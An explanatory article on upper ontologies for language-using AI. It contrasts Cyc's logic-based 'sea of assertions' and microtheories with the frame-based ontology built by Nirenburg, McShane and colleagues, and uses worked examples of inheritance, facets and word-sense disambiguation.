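# Upper ontologies for language-using AI systems: Cyc's "sea of assertions" and the case for designing an ontology around its task

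## What is an upper ontology, and why would a system that uses language need one?

In artificial intelligence, an ontology is a machine-readable inventory of kinds of things, their properties and the relations between them. An upper ontology is the most general part, with entries such as *object*, *event* and *relation* that should apply to any subject, from chess to surgery. Researchers have been building large ontologies since the 1980s, mostly hoping to give programs some of the background knowledge that people use when they talk and read. Two of the longest-running efforts are Cyc, which Douglas Lenat started in 1984 to write down common sense by hand, and the ontology that Sergei Nirenburg, Marjorie McShane and their colleagues, now at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, have spent three decades building for agents that understand language. The two groups disagree about how to organise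 an ontology and, to some extent, about what it is for.

The word "ontology" comes from philosophy, where it means a theory of what exists. Aristotle's ontology had basic categories such as substance and quality. In computer science, an ontology is something people design. *Ontology (Definition)* (Gruber, 2008) describes it as an artifact built to model knowledge about some domain, "real or imagined". It has a vocabulary and constraints on how a program may combine the terms in that vocabulary. For example, Cyc has a relation `biologicalMother`, and *An Introduction to the Syntax and Content of Cyc* (Matuszek, Cabral and colleagues, 2006) explains that its first argument must be an animal and its second a female animal. A program with that constraint can reject the grammatical sentence "Julia gave birth to a prime number", because a prime number is not an animal.

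Some critics find Gruber's definition too broad, since a plain glossary would satisfy it. Gruber more or less accepts this and replies that an ontology is a product of engineering, so its use defines it. This leaves open whose use counts.

### Frames and assertions

The entries in an ontology are concepts, which are named kinds of thing. A concept is distinct from the words that express it and from its instances, which are the particular things that fall under it. Harriet Beecher Stowe is an instance of the concept *Person*, and a single F-16 with its own serial number is an instance of the concept *F-16*. These examples come from *Toward the Use of an Upper Ontology* (Semy, Pulvermacher and Obrst, 2004), an evaluation written with US government and military uses in mind. A knowledge base is broader than an ontology and holds any formal statements, about concepts or instances, that a program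 can reason over.

One way to write down such knowledge is as assertions, each of which is a single formal statement of a fact or a rule. *Assertion*, a glossary entry from Cyc's developer, Cycorp, lists an assertion's parts as a sentence in Cyc's formal language, a truth value, and the context in which the sentence has that truth value.

The alternative is the frame, a record that gathers what is known about one thing into named slots. In *A Framework for Representing Knowledge*, the classic statement of the idea, Minsky (1974) complained that AI and psychology had tried to represent knowledge as "collections of separate, simple fragments" when common sense seemed to work in larger chunks. Minsky's frames represented stereotyped situations, such as a child's birthday party, and their slots started with default values that new information could easily replace. Ontology builders also use frames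 to describe single concepts.

Four facts about birds are enough to show both forms. Birds are animals, birds have feathers, birds fly, and penguins are birds that do not fly. As frames:

```
BIRD
    is-a        ANIMAL
    covering    FEATHERS
    flies       yes (default)

PENGUIN
    is-a        BIRD
    flies       no
```

To find out whether a penguin has feathers, a program looks in the PENGUIN record, finds no slot for covering, and follows the is-a link up to BIRD, where it finds the answer. This is inheritance, which gives a concept the properties of the concepts above it without anyone restating them. To find out whether a penguin flies, the program finds "no" in the PENGUIN record and stops there, so the local value overrides the default in BIRD.

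The same facts as a list of assertions:

```
1. Every bird is an animal.
2. Every bird has feathers.
3. Every bird flies. (true by default)
4. Every penguin is a bird.
5. No penguin flies.
```

Inheritance still works here, but as deduction. Statements 4 and 2 together imply that every penguin has feathers. The statements are no longer grouped into records, though. Statement 4 mentions both penguins and birds, and it belongs no more to one than to the other. For this reason, *The Cyc Knowledge Base* calls Cyc's own store a "sea of assertions".

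Statements 3 and 4 imply that penguins fly, but statement 5, the exception, is that they do not. In classical logic a new premise never cancels an old conclusion, so both would stand and the list would contradict itself. The words "true by default" prevent this. Cycorp's *Default true* defines such an assertion as one that holds in all cases unless there is evidence to the contrary, and an author working in Cyc can also attach an explicit exception to it. Logicians call this kind of reasoning non-monotonic, and birds are the standard example. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic*, we infer that Tweety flies from the fact that Tweety is a bird, then withdraw the inference when we learn more.

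Almost all common-sense knowledge needs to be stated as defaults, which allow exceptions. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, gives a typical entry, that you can usually see people's noses but not their hearts. Heart surgery is an exception. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, point out that even the rule that every person has an older biological mother must have an exception somewhere, or there would already have been infinitely many people.

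Frames handle exceptions neatly, but an override looks just like a mistake. Nirenburg, McShane and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Knowledge Workers*, had a language model propose new entries for their ontology and lexicon. When a proposal contradicts an inherited value, their procedure flags it for human review, because it could be a real exception, like the penguin, or an error.

### Upper, middle and domain levels

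The is-a links in a large ontology form a tall hierarchy, which builders commonly divide into three levels. For Semy and colleagues, an upper ontology holds basic, universal concepts that apply to every domain. A mid-level ontology holds widely useful concepts, such as time and location, and connects the upper ontology to domain ontologies, which each hold the concepts of one subject area. Their sample hierarchy starts from "most general thing" and goes down through process, location and geographic area of interest to the airspace and target area that a military planner cares about.

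Cyc's builders divide their knowledge base in much the same way. Matuszek and colleagues give *event* as an example from the upper level, *social gathering* from the middle and *chemical reaction* from the lower. The upper level is the smallest, but the rest of the knowledge base refers to it most widely. The lower level contains the most knowledge, and each piece of it applies to the fewest things.

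Stacking the levels saves work because facts entered at a higher level don't have to be repeated at lower ones. Matuszek and colleagues give the example of Martin Luther burning a papal document in Wittenberg in 1520. Once someone enters the occasion as an instance of *social gathering*, Cyc can infer that it was an event and that it had attendees. That person then adds only the details specific to the occasion: the date, the town, Luther himself, and at least forty university students.

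Semy and colleagues wanted a different benefit from upper ontologies, which was to help separate systems exchange data. If two databases tie their terms to the same upper ontology, translating between them should in theory be easier, and a search engine could distinguish horses from cars labelled "mustang". A designer can derive domain concepts from the upper ontology or map an existing domain ontology to it. They expect mapping to be harder, since the existing ontology may be inconsistent with the upper one. Several upper ontologies, such as SUMO (the Suggested Upper Merged Ontology), have competed to become the standard.

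The term "upper ontology" is used in more than one sense. Semy and colleagues limit it to concepts that are generic, abstract and philosophical. In *Knowledge Engineering in the Long Game of Artificial Intelligence*, McShane, English and Nirenburg (2022) count around 9,000 concepts in their ontology, most of them from what they call the general domain, and note that people sometimes call this an upper ontology too. Their example entry is *surgery*, which is neither very abstract nor philosophical. The argument between their group and Cyc's concerns general knowledge in this wider sense. The concepts *object* and *event* alone would not help a system much with a sentence about a hospital.

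### Knowledge of words and knowledge of the world

In McShane and colleagues' example, "The surgeon just started the operation", the word "operation" could mean a surgical procedure or a military campaign, among other things. The grammar fits both meanings, since generals start operations too. Human readers take the word to mean surgery without noticing the alternative, because they know what surgeons do.

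A program in their style would get there roughly as follows. It parses the sentence and finds that "surgeon" is the subject of "started" and "operation" its object. It then consults a lexicon, the store that links the words and constructions of a language to concepts in the ontology. Under "operation" it finds at least two candidates, SURGERY and MILITARY-OPERATION. The lexicon can take it no further. So the program turns to the ontology, where the frame for SURGERY has a slot for the agent, the one who performs it. The default filler is a surgeon, any physician is within the normal range, and any human will do at a stretch. The surgeon in the sentence matches the default exactly, which is a good reason to prefer SURGERY. (Strictly, the surgeon is the agent of the starting, so the program also has to assume that whoever starts an operation is the one performing it.)

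Linguists call a limit on what can fill a role a selectional constraint. Here the constraint means that "operation" *likely* refers to SURGERY, as McShane and colleagues put it, but it doesn't exclude the other reading, because an army surgeon could conceivably launch a campaign. The program produces a structure of linked instances, with SURGERY-1 at the centre and the surgeon attached as its agent. McShane and colleagues call this structure a text meaning representation.

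The lexicon therefore describes words, and the ontology describes the world. Cyc's proponents Lenat and Marcus make the same distinction. In their view, a writing pen would be smaller than a penitentiary even if English did not use "pen" for both. Understanding Lenat's older examples, "The box is in the pen" and "The pen is in the box", requires both kinds of knowledge. A system gets the possible meanings of "pen" from a lexicon and chooses between them using knowledge about the sizes of things.

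Separating the lexicon from the ontology is most useful where languages distinguish things differently. Lenat notes that Japanese has no single word for liquid water, so a translator has to choose between a word for cold water and a word for hot. Suppose Mary pours water into a teakettle and, when it whistles, pours the water into her cup. The Japanese lexicon needs two entries where the English one has "water", but a whistling kettle implies hot water in either language, and a translation program needs that fact to get the second word right.

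Even within one language, words do not correspond one-to-one with concepts. Nirenburg and colleagues have about 30,000 English word senses for about 9,000 concepts. "Cook" and "bake" both map to PREPARE-FOOD, and the lexicon entry for "bake" narrows the food to baked goods and the instrument to an oven. They reuse an existing concept rather than create a new one if it supports the inferences that the context and application require, because needless concepts make an ontology harder to reuse and maintain.

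Ambiguous words are only the most obvious case in which understanding language takes knowledge of the world. In "Our local pool was closed because the filter was broken", another example from McShane and colleagues, the writer says "the filter" without having mentioned one, so the reader must know that pools have filters. When a doctor says "I think you have achalasia", a program without "achalasia" in its vocabulary can still guess that it names a disease. Pronouns can also require such knowledge. In Lenat's example, "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", "they" refers to the police, but it would refer to the demonstrators if "feared" were replaced with "advocated".

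Large language models, which learn from text and contain no hand-built ontology, now routinely handle sentences like these, although Lenat wrote in 1995 that statistics and word frequencies do not resolve such questions. In *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI*, written after a workshop of more than 50 researchers, Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025) grant that the models do very well on tasks that require knowledge about the world. They still argue for a curated resource because a model's knowledge is mostly implicit and it has been difficult to guarantee how and when the model will use it, whereas a person can examine and verify an entry in an ontology. Lenat also wrote that nobody knew how far a user would get with something simpler than Cyc, and Chaudhri and colleagues think the field has still not conclusively settled that.

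Those who want explicit knowledge disagree about whether to write down common sense first and find uses for it afterwards, or to choose what to include based on the intended uses. Cyc's builders aim for a general store of common sense. Matuszek and colleagues want it to support "unforeseen (and even unforeseeable)" tasks, arguing that systems with only specialised knowledge tend to be brittle and hard to extend to new problems. McShane and colleagues think that Cyc's sea of assertions complicates machine reasoning, and that their own ontology serves their agents better than the alternatives because it responds to what those agents need. They too want agents that can move between domains, and they criticise systems that work in only one.

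## What does it mean to call Cyc a "sea of assertions"?

The phrase comes from Cyc's builders, who meant it as a plain description. *The Cyc Knowledge Base* states that Cyc "is not a frame-based system" and offers the sea as the picture to have in mind instead. McShane and colleagues later used the phrase as a criticism, and someone who met it only there could easily imagine millions of sentences in no order.

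Cyc has a deep hierarchy of concepts, and properties pass down it much as they pass from BIRD to PENGUIN in a set of frames. But it has no frame for BIRD that a builder could open and edit as a unit.

### CycL

Cyc's builders write every assertion in CycL, a formal language based on logic. In its simplest sentences, as Cycorp defines them, a list in parentheses starts with a predicate, which names a relation, and continues with the things related. A few facts about penguins would look roughly like this:

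```
(isa Tweety Penguin)
(genls Penguin Bird)
(genls Bird Animal)
(implies
   (isa ?X Penguin)
   (not (canFly ?X)))
```

The last of these is a rule. Its variable, `?X`, stands for anything whatever, so the rule says that if a thing is a penguin, it can't fly. (`canFly` is made up for the example. Real CycL terms also carry a prefix, as in `#$Dog`, which writers often leave out.)

CycL distinguishes individuals, such as Tweety, from collections, such as the collection of all penguins. The predicate `isa` links a thing to a collection it belongs to, and `genls` links a collection to a wider one. By an axiom connecting the two predicates, an instance of a collection is also an instance of any wider collection linked to that collection by `genls`. If Tweety is a penguin, penguins are birds, and birds are animals, applying the axiom twice shows that Tweety is an animal.

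English uses "is a" for both `genls` and `isa`, which makes them easy to confuse, but only `genls` is transitive. Matuszek and colleagues list *Event* as an instance of *TemporalStuffType*, a collection whose members are themselves collections. Luther's burning of the papal document is an instance of *Event*, but it is not an instance of *TemporalStuffType*, because it is a single occasion and not a collection.

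Collections of collections let the builders say once how a whole class of things behaves. For example, a collection belongs to *ExistingStuffType* if dividing one of its instances gives you more instances, at least down to some level of detail. This covers one of Lenat's examples of common sense, that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter but half a table is not a table. Once someone classifies a new substance as stuff, the rule applies to it too.

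Cyc treats predicates the same way, since they are also terms in the knowledge base. The predicate `biologicalMother` belongs to a collection of relations that nothing can bear to itself, so one axiom about the collection covers all of them. Predicates also have their own hierarchy. Because `catalyst` falls under `unchangedActors`, Cyc can infer that if some chlorophyll was the catalyst in a reaction, the reaction left it unchanged.

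CycL also has functions, which build new terms out of old ones. *Mapping Ontologies into Cyc* (Reed and Lenat, 2002) gives the example `(GovernmentFn Sudan)`, which denotes the government of Sudan. With this function, the builders don't have to create a separate term for each government. A function can also take another function's result as its argument. For instance, the date of Luther's bonfire is written as a day function applied to a month function applied to a year function. Because this nesting has no limit, Cyc can refer to infinitely many things that nobody has named.

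Finally, a CycL sentence can relate more than two things, and it can contain another sentence. Cycorp's *Frequently Asked Questions* has an example of each. In the first, a bull charged a man instead of ignoring him because the man's shirt was red instead of green. Stating that cause needs a relation with four arguments, two for the shirts and two for what the bull might do. The second, "Casey believes that Lara had coffee with breakfast", has a whole sentence where a simpler one would have an object.

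In a system of frames, someone has to decide whether the statement in the bull example goes in the record for shirts, bulls or charging. Cyc's sea of assertions doesn't require this choice, and a program can reach the statement from any of its terms.

### Why no person is a country

A proof that Reed and Lenat print in full shows how much hierarchy there is in Cyc. Cycorp was linking other organisations' data to Cyc, and at a workshop for the US Army's intelligence command, the data included names picked out of text and labelled by type. One possible mapping would have made "Algerian" a geographical location, but Cyc parsed the word as a term for an Algerian person, and constraints in its ontology blocked the mapping. As part of the explanation, Reed and Lenat show how Cyc deduces that no person is a country.

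The proof uses two chains of `genls` assertions, one starting from each collection:

```
Person                        IndependentCountry
  -> Primate                    -> Country
  -> Eutheria                   -> GeopoliticalEntity
  -> Mammal                     -> Organization
  -> Homeotherm                 -> Artifact-Generic
  -> Animal
  -> EukaryoticOrganism
  -> Organism-Whole
  -> BiologicalLivingObject
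```

Eutheria are placental mammals, and homeotherms are warm-blooded animals. One more assertion connects the two chains at the top. It makes `BiologicalLivingObject` and `Artifact-Generic` disjoint, meaning that nothing belongs to both.

Suppose something were both a person and an independent country. It would be a living object, eight steps up the left-hand chain, and an artifact, four steps up the right-hand chain. Nothing can be both a living object and an artifact, so no such thing exists.

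In the proof, a country counts as an artifact because it is an organisation that people set up. Cyc has separate terms for the nation and the island, *Ireland-TheNation* and *Ireland-TheIsland*, and the proof concerns countries in the sense of nations.

The proof uses thirteen assertions. One mentions persons, one mentions independent countries, and none mentions both. As far as this proof shows, the fact that no person is a country is therefore not stated anywhere in Cyc, and entering it would be a waste of time. The same disjointness assertion also rules out a mouse that is a country and a person who is a political party.

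In a taxonomy of 10,000 groups of animals and plants, stating separately that each pair doesn't overlap (no mouse is a moose, and so on) would take up to fifty million assertions. A single rule that treats any two groups as disjoint unless one is known to include the other can replace them all. But a mistake in a high-level assertion also affects everything below it. For example, the assertion that separates living things from artifacts would seem to prevent anyone from entering a genetically engineered bacterium as an artifact.

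Most of this proof would look the same in a frame system, where a program would climb the is-a links from PERSON and from COUNTRY just as it climbs from PENGUIN to BIRD. The difference is the assertion at the top that living things and artifacts are disjoint. Because this assertion is equally about both categories, a frame system would have to either store it in one category's record and check that record when reasoning about the other, or store it in both and keep the copies consistent.

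A collection in Cyc's hierarchy can have several parents, so the hierarchy is not a simple tree. *CombustionReaction* is both a chemical reaction and a combustion process. When Cycorp imported a medical vocabulary, its staff placed the inferior mesenteric vein, which drains part of the large intestine, under both *Vein* and *DirectedCustomaryPath*, so that Cyc could reason about it as a route with a direction.

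Cycorp's staff try to enter each fact at the most general level at which it holds, so that more specific concepts inherit it. For example, "All mammals have heads" covers horses, so they would not enter a separate fact about horses. Another example is that if you pinch a conduit while fluid is flowing through it, pressure builds upstream and drops downstream. Cycorp points out that this one piece of knowledge applies to drinking straws, veins, hoses and the standpipes on oil rigs.

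### From frames to logic

Cyc started out much closer to a frame system. CycL began as an extension of RLL, the "Representation Language Language", which Lenat and his student Russell Greiner developed at Stanford in 1979 and 1980. RLL organised knowledge into units with slots. By 1989, five years into the project, CycL had expanded into a higher-order logic, which can express statements about relations and other statements as well as about ordinary things.

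The limits of a plain frame suggest why. A slot links a concept, the name of the slot and a value. Cycorp explains its use of a richer language by arguing against triplestores, databases in which every entry is a subject, a relation and an object. It says a triplestore can handle "Casey works as an engineer", but that the sentence about what Casey believes is very complicated to represent there. A slot has the same three-part structure, so the objection also applies to frames. A frame also has no obvious place for "either the filter or the pump is broken", because this is not a fact about either one alone.

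A frame system can work around this by creating an extra record for the event or the belief itself, or by attaching a small procedure to a slot. Cyc's builders instead made the language more expressive and gave up the frame as the unit of storage. This moved them back towards the separate fragments that Minsky had complained about in 1974.

Cyc still has traces of frames. Its vocabulary includes "slots" for the roles that things play in events, and `catalyst` is classified as an `ActorSlot`. Matuszek and colleagues describe two assertions about the concept *SocialGathering*. One requires every gathering to have attendees, and the other suggests that whoever enters a gathering into Cyc should probably give its date. Together, these look a lot like a frame for social gatherings, with one required slot and one recommended slot.

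A program could produce something like a frame for any Cyc concept by collecting all the assertions that mention it. Unlike with real frames, the same assertion would appear in several collections. For instance, the assertion that social gatherings are disjoint from conflicts would appear under both concepts. Also, nobody has picked out which of the collected facts are important.

### Microtheories

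The sea is divided by context rather than by concept. Every assertion belongs to a microtheory, a bundle of assertions that share assumptions. Reed and Lenat explain that these assumptions are themselves assertions, about things like time, place, topic and level of detail.

Cycorp illustrates the idea with *The Simpsons*. Bart is a male fourth-grader in the microtheory for the show and a cartoon character in the microtheory for facts about the real world. Cyc also contains the assertion that a cartoon character can't be a real person, so these statements would contradict each other in a single store. Rules about which side of the road to drive on would also conflict, since they differ between England and the United States. Theories in physics can conflict too, so Cycorp's builders can keep Newtonian and quantum mechanics separate and use whichever suits the problem.

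Defaults would be the wrong tool here. They handle the penguin, which is an exception to a rule about birds within one consistent picture of the world. Left-hand and right-hand driving are each correct where they apply, so neither is an exception to the other.

A microtheory can also contain all and only the beliefs of a particular person. Cyc can then infer what that person could reasonably conclude, even if Cyc does not treat those beliefs as true.

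Microtheories also form a hierarchy. Through a predicate called `genlMt`, a specific microtheory inherits everything that holds in a more general one. A microtheory of English traffic law therefore doesn't need to repeat what a car is. When someone asks a question in one context, Cyc can ignore every microtheory that this context doesn't inherit from. Cyc's builders give this narrower search as one reason for having microtheories, along with being able to store statements that appear to conflict.

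Cyc has "hundreds" of microtheories according to the undated documentation that describes the sea of assertions, and it had some 6,000 about 25 years into the project. Microtheories are themselves terms in the knowledge base, so Cyc can hold assertions about them. When Cycorp imported a set of US government codes for foreign countries and their subdivisions, it gave the codes their own microtheory and planned to create another for any new edition.

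So consistency in Cyc is local. Cycorp says this allowed it to build such a large knowledge base, because its staff have to check for contradictions only within a context. But someone has to decide which context each assertion belongs in. This is a bit like deciding which frame it belongs in, although there are far fewer contexts than concepts.

### Size and age

Cyc's published size depends on when someone counted and what they counted. In 1995, Lenat reported about 100,000 general concepts and a million hand-written axioms, after a person-century of work. Cyc had inferred and stored millions more. Reed and Lenat reported similar figures for 2002, with over a million hand-written assertions and over 100,000 terms, though both are lower bounds. In 2006, Matuszek and colleagues reported more than 2.2 million assertions about more than 250,000 terms, the result of roughly 900 person-years of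 work. Their count may have been slightly out of date, since Cycorp had given the same figures for mid-2004.

The knowledge base grew much faster after that, and by 2017 it had about 24.5 million assertions and 1.5 million terms. Cycorp's *Frequently Asked Questions*, which dates from spring 2019 judging by the Amazon share price it quotes, gives "some 25 million" assertions. PlanetKR's *Douglas B. Lenat*, an obituary sent to knowledge representation researchers in 2023, gives more than 25 million, along with more than 2,000 person-years of work. It calls the assertions rules, although many are simple facts. The highest figure is in Liu's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), an essay based on archival research, which gives approximately 30 million assertions and a cost of $200 million.

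Cyc had about nine assertions per term in 2006 and sixteen in 2017. These averages understate how much Cyc holds on a typical concept, because an assertion mentions several terms and adds to what Cyc holds on each of them. The older documentation, from a time when Cyc had only tens of thousands of terms, gives several dozen hand-entered assertions "about/involving" each one. In a sea of assertions, there is no sharp difference between being about a term and involving it.

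The total number of assertions also doesn't show much about what Cyc can answer. Thirteen assertions were enough to answer the question about persons and countries, and the same thirteen answer many others. Cycorp says that quantity is one of several virtues and that these can conflict, because drawing inferences often becomes harder as a system's knowledge grows. It also tries to keep what it calls data, such as share prices and individual people's birthdays, in outside databases that Cyc can consult. In the late 1990s, however, its staff imported over 5,900 facts from the CIA's *World Factbook*, including the length of Ireland's gas pipelines.

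The project began at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), an American research consortium, and left at the end of 1994 to become Cycorp, with Lenat as chief executive. Lenat died on August 31, 2023, at 72, as Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* reports. Liu judges the whole project a failure. Lenat had predicted that, once people had entered enough knowledge by hand, Cyc would start to learn by reading and running its own experiments, but Liu writes that this breakthrough never came. Cycorp's website still offers the system to clients, mainly in energy, healthcare and finance, and still gives the figure of 25 million.

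Most outsiders who used Cyc directly used OpenCyc, a free subset that Cycorp first released in 2002. The 2006 version had 47,000 terms and 306,000 assertions. Matuszek and colleagues describe it as essentially the taxonomy of the full system, and they concede that the common complaint that it had too few rules has some merit. Anyone who knew Cyc only from OpenCyc would thus have seen a hierarchy of concepts and little else, which is nearly the opposite of an unstructured mass of assertions.

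Cycorp withdrew OpenCyc in 2017, partly because people kept mistaking it for Cyc itself. *A Brief Introduction to the OpenCyc Ontology* (Forbus, 2019) notes that Northwestern University's NextKB builds on OpenCyc's ontology, and that Cyc inspired SUMO, a rival upper ontology.

### The phrase as a criticism

McShane and colleagues claim in their 2022 paper that their own ontology serves their agents better than the alternatives. In a footnote to that claim, they name Cyc as one alternative and applaud its team for trying to build an ontology of realistic size, but object that organising knowledge as a sea of assertions "complicates its use in machine reasoning".

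The footnote gives no further argument, but refers readers to Section 1.4.4.1 of *Linguistics for the Age of AI* (McShane and Nirenburg, 2021) for discussion. The book presents a model of language understanding for intelligent agents. Its standard of success is "actionability", meaning that an agent's interpretation of what someone said should be deep, precise and confident enough for the agent to reason about what to do. (The book also uses the word "microtheories", but for its accounts of particular linguistic topics, such as coreference.) McShane and Nirenburg are therefore mostly concerned with the reasoning an agent does during a conversation, such as choosing among a word's meanings or working out what "the filter" refers to.

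The objection to Cyc is plausibly about what a program finds when it looks up a concept. It can't be that Cyc lacks a hierarchy or inheritance, because Cyc has both, and its hierarchy is more elaborate than a simple frame system needs. McShane and colleagues hold that a concept's meaning in their ontology is the meaning of everything in its frame. An agent that looks up SURGERY gets a short list, written by someone who had to decide what mattered about surgery, with the typical filler of each role marked as typical. If it looked up the corresponding concept in Cyc, it would get every assertion in which the concept occurs, including those mainly of interest to someone reasoning about something else.

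If that is the complaint, it is more about selecting knowledge than structuring it. The facts that an agent needs to understand "The surgeon just started the operation" could all be in Cyc, and CycL could certainly express them. But the agent would need a way to pick them out quickly from everything else that mentions surgery. Cyc's builders address this by leaving the knowledge base as it is and putting shortcuts into the inference engine, the program that does the reasoning.

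## How does an ontology built for language processing work?

Nirenburg's group first built its ontology for machine translation. In the mid-1990s, the group worked at New Mexico State University with the US Department of Defense to develop Mikrokosmos, a system for translating Spanish news articles about company mergers and acquisitions into English. They planned to convert the Spanish into a language-neutral representation of its meaning, then generate English from that representation. The ontology supplied the concepts for both the representation and the lexicon entries for Spanish words, so a Japanese or Russian lexicon could use the same concepts.

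The ontology had to cover more than mergers because reporters write about mergers in ordinary language. Mahesh (1996), in *Ontology Development for Machine Translation*, explains that it needed everyday concepts such as BRAIN and SURGERY, but not the technical terms of brain surgeons.

The team started with about 2,000 concepts from earlier projects at Carnegie Mellon University and had about 4,600 by 1996. *An Implemented, Integrative Approach to Ontology-Based NLP and Interlingua* (McShane, Nirenburg and Beale, 2005) gives 6,000 for OntoSem, the successor to Mikrokosmos. By 2022 there were about 9,000, in the ontology of what the group now calls language-endowed intelligent agents, or LEIAs. The ontology therefore roughly doubled in 26 years, growing much more slowly than Cyc's. The entries haven't become much fuller, as a concept had an average of 10 to 15 slots in 1996, 16 properties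 in 2005 and 15 in 2022.

While building Mikrokosmos, the team agreed on how to treat linguistic problems much more often than its members had on other projects. In *Prolegomena to the Philosophy of Linguistics*, Raskin and Nirenburg (2001) suspected that this was because the team shared an unstated theory. They stated it in the book *Ontological Semantics* (2004), whose chapter *The Static Knowledge Sources* describes the ontology's format.

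### Objects, events and properties

The root of the hierarchy is a concept called ALL, which has three branches:

```
ALL
    OBJECT      physical, mental and social objects
    EVENT       physical, mental and social events
    PROPERTY    relations and attributes
```

When a program reads a text, it creates instances of objects and events, such as a particular company or a particular purchase. It doesn't normally create instances of properties, which serve as slots in the frames for objects and events. A property is either a relation, which links one concept to another, as OWNED-BY links a thing to its owner, or an attribute, which links a concept to a number or a fixed label. Every relation has an inverse, so a program can get from the thing to the owner through OWNED-BY and back through OWNER-OF. By 2004 the ontology had about 300 properties. Its builders regarded these as the primitives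 and every other concept as a named bundle of properties and values.

It isn't always obvious which branch something belongs in. Owning a company could be a long event that starts when someone acquires the company, or a relation between the company and its owner. Without the event, nothing would connect ownership to ACQUIRE, and without the relation, the ontology would have no direct link between owner and company. Mikrokosmos has both, and Mahesh accepts the redundancy.

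Mahesh also gives a formal specification of the ontology, in 36 axioms built on a single basic predicate, `slot`. It relates a concept, a slot, a facet (a label on the slot's value, explained below) and a filler. For example:

```
slot(ACQUIRE, AGENT, SEM, HUMAN)
```

This means that whoever acquires something is normally human. In principle, someone could write out the whole ontology as a list of assertions, which makes it look more like Cyc than the word "frame" suggests. But every assertion on the list would have the same form, with the concept whose frame it belongs to as its first argument, whereas a Cyc assertion can have any form that CycL allows and belongs to no particular term.

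### Inheritance and how to stop it

Concepts inherit slots, as in the earlier example of birds and penguins. In 2005, McShane and colleagues were using inheritance to import outside vocabularies. They had extracted a tree of about 250,000 concepts from medical resources, most of which had few properties of their own. If someone attaches an imported tree of surgical procedures under the concept for surgery, an appendectomy inherits the usual agent, instruments and location of an operation, but not the fact that the surgeon removes an appendix.

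Sometimes a concept should not inherit a slot from its parent. Mahesh's team put an AGENT slot on EVENT so that all events would inherit it, but passive mental events and involuntary perceptions have no agent. The team blocked the slot for those two groups with a special filler, `*nothing*`, that no instance can match. It used the same filler to block the theme slot for RUN. Other kinds of movement can have a theme, the thing that someone moves, but as Mahesh puts it, "you don't run somebody else".

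A concept can have more than one parent, but it must then satisfy all of them. LABORATORY is hard to place because some laboratories belong to businesses and others to universities. If its parents were both FOR-PROFIT-ORGANIZATION and NON-PROFIT-ORGANIZATION, every laboratory would have to be both. The team instead made LABORATORY a sibling of these two concepts and gave it two children, one for industrial laboratories and one for academic ones. Each child also has the appropriate kind of organisation as a parent.

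Someone browsing the hierarchy could easily conclude that laboratories are neither for-profit nor non-profit, and Mahesh concedes that the notation can't prevent this. It also can't express that two sibling concepts have no members in common. Cyc's proof that no person is a country depended on an assertion of that kind, so the proof would not have been possible in Mikrokosmos. The only such separation in Mahesh's axioms is at the top of the hierarchy, between objects, events and properties.

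### Facets

In the bird frames, a slot had either a fixed value or a default. That is too crude for understanding language, because people constantly say things that are unusual but perfectly intelligible. The ontology therefore labels the fillers of a slot with facets. The 2004 book builds up an entry for PAY to explain them:

| Slot of PAY | default | sem | relaxable-to |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGENT | none | HUMAN | ORGANIZATION |
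| THEME | MONEY | COMMODITY | EVENT |
| PATIENT | none | HUMAN | ORGANIZATION |

The agent pays, the patient receives the payment, and the theme is what changes hands. The `sem` facet gives the normal range, which for the theme is any commodity. The `default` facet gives the most expected filler, money, which always lies within the normal range. The `relaxable-to` facet gives how far a speaker can go beyond the normal range before the sentence stops making sense. In the book's example, John repays Bill's hospitality by giving a lecture in Bill's class. A lecture is an event, not a commodity, but it falls within this limit. The `value` facet records facts, such as that the Earth has one moon.

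A program checks the filler of a slot in the sentence against the facets in order, first the default, then `sem`, and then `relaxable-to`. If the filler matches none of them, the program should treat the sentence as anomalous or look for another meaning.

In 1996, `relaxable-to` still appeared only in the lexicon, and defaults were still rare because the team had decided not to let concepts inherit them. Moving `relaxable-to` into the ontology looks like an improvement. The fact that companies as well as people can pay is about paying, not the English word "pay", so recording it in the ontology avoids repeating it in every language's lexicon.

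### Acquiring a company or learning it

Mahesh's main example is a headline-like sentence from the domain of mergers, "El grupo Roche adquirió Docteur Andreu". The Spanish verb *adquirir* can mean to acquire something or to learn it, so the lexicon maps it to two concepts. This is a simplified version of the entry:

```
adquirir (verb)
    ACQUIRE
        AGENT     relaxable-to   ORGANIZATION
        SOURCE    relaxable-to   ORGANIZATION
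    LEARN
        THEME     sem            ABSTRACT-OBJECT
        SOURCE    default        TEACHER, BOOK
```

The entry contains only what the Spanish word adds or changes. The rest comes from the ontology, where the frame for ACQUIRE includes these slots:

```
ACQUIRE
    IS-A      value   TRANSFER-POSSESSION
    AGENT     sem     HUMAN
    THEME     sem     OBJECT
    SOURCE    sem     HUMAN
```

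The program first parses the sentence and finds that "El grupo Roche" is the subject and "Docteur Andreu" the object. In both senses of the verb, the subject supplies the agent and the object supplies the theme, so to choose between them the program has to find out what kind of thing Docteur Andreu is. Mikrokosmos keeps proper names in a separate store, the onomasticon, where Docteur Andreu is listed as a corporation, although it sounds like a person.

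The program then tests the two candidates. LEARN needs an abstract object as its theme. The is-a links from CORPORATION lead up through ORGANIZATION and SOCIAL-OBJECT to OBJECT without passing through ABSTRACT-OBJECT, so LEARN fails. ACQUIRE needs only an OBJECT, and a corporation is one. The program chooses ACQUIRE, and the sentence means that the Roche group bought Docteur Andreu.

Mahesh explains only the theme, but the agent is constrained too. The ontology requires the agent of ACQUIRE to be human, and Roche is a company. This constraint would often fail in a system that reads about corporate takeovers, but the lexicon entry relaxes it to allow an ORGANIZATION. The winning interpretation therefore meets the theme constraint exactly and the agent constraint only in its relaxed form.

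### Measuring a near miss

According to Mahesh, most sentences don't satisfy the constraints directly, and often none of the candidate meanings fits completely. So Mikrokosmos also measures how closely a filler fits. It searches the ontology for the shortest path between the concept that a slot requires and the concept that the text supplies, following any slot and not just the is-a links. A shorter path means a better fit, and the program prefers the meaning that comes closest to satisfying its constraints.

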